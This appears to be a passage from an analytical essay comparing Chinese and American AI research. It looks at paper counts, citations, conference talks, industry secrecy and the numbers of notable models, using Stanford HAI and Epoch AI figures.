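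| Conference talks | United States ahead at ICLR 2026 | No equivalent |

In both columns China first led in the number of papers, then reached the American level in citations, and finally took the lead in selective venues. The 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 are about 0.04% of the papers in Stanford HAI's index, a far more exclusive group than the top 5% by citations, so it is no surprise that China caught up there later.

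Chemistry probably followed the same order more slowly. China was publishing about as many indexed chemistry papers as the United States by around 2010, and took the lead in the Nature Index's chemistry journals eight to eleven years later, in 2018 or 2021. In AI, China went from leading in journal papers to leading at NeurIPS in eight years, and to leading at ACL in at most four.

Chemistry has no distinction as selective and regular as a talk at ICLR. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a paper in *Nature*, where China still has only about a sixth of the corresponding authors, although that figure covers every science. China's lead at the very top may therefore come late in every field.

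China's share of conference talks has also grown. Only 1% of talk authors at NeurIPS 2017 worked at Chinese institutions, whereas Chinese institutions had about 30% of the affiliations on talks at ICLR 2026. The conferences and units differ, but no difference in definition could produce a change that large.

China most likely lagged in AI because American companies published their research freely and Chinese institutions long undervalued conference papers when rewarding researchers. Both factors were stronger in AI than in other fields. If they explain the lag, it should end as they weaken, since Chinese institutions began to recognise conferences in the 2010s and American companies have since become more secretive.

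### Unpublished research

Companies now produce nearly all notable AI models, but their share of the most-cited papers has fallen. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 19 from 2022 and 6 from 2024.

The fall exaggerates how far companies have withdrawn, because Stanford HAI has a separate category for papers that companies wrote with universities. Google was on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft was on five, so some of their papers must have had university co-authors. Companies now rarely write influential papers by themselves.

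The United States had 18 fewer papers in the top 100 in 2024 than in 2021, while industry had 11 fewer. Even if all 11 of those industry papers had been American, the other seven lost American papers would have to be from universities or joint work.

Secrecy can lower a country's paper count without reducing its research. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 researchers, who each publish one paper a year. If companies in one country hire 300 of its researchers and publish none of their work, that country's papers fall to 700 and its share of the total falls from 50% to 41%. If the companies hired the most talented people, as they usually try to, its share of the most-cited papers would fall even more than its share of all papers.

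China had 342 more first authors than the United States at NeurIPS 2025. Withheld research could explain that whole lead only if American companies held back about 340 more papers of NeurIPS quality than Chinese companies did, or 19% of the American total. That is possible, since the largest American AI companies employ thousands of technical staff, but nobody outside the companies can count the papers they chose not to write.

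Chinese companies also withhold information. Developers kept back the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so at least half of China's 30 came without it. But the companies that Stanford HAI names for withholding basic facts about their models are all American, while DeepSeek has described its main models in papers with long lists of authors. Secrecy therefore probably lowers the American counts more than the Chinese ones.

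The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China 30, according to Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. Four companies released most of the American models, with 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 7 from Anthropic and 5 from xAI. Alibaba released 11, more than a third of China's total.

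The numbers depend on how often companies release new versions and on what Epoch AI considers notable. A model counts for every country with an author on the paper that introduced it. Comparing years is risky because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The new edition of the index reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025, so the American figure for 2024 must now be above 50. The previous edition gave 40 for the United States and 15 for China, which would wrongly suggest that both grew in 2025.

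The American lead in models is therefore larger than China's lead in papers at NeurIPS, but it comes from far fewer organisations. If secrecy explains a large part of the American decline in papers, the decline should be steepest in language models, where companies have the most to protect, and slight in subjects such as learning theory, where they have little. The conferences publish enough information to check this, but no published count seems to break down national shares by subject.
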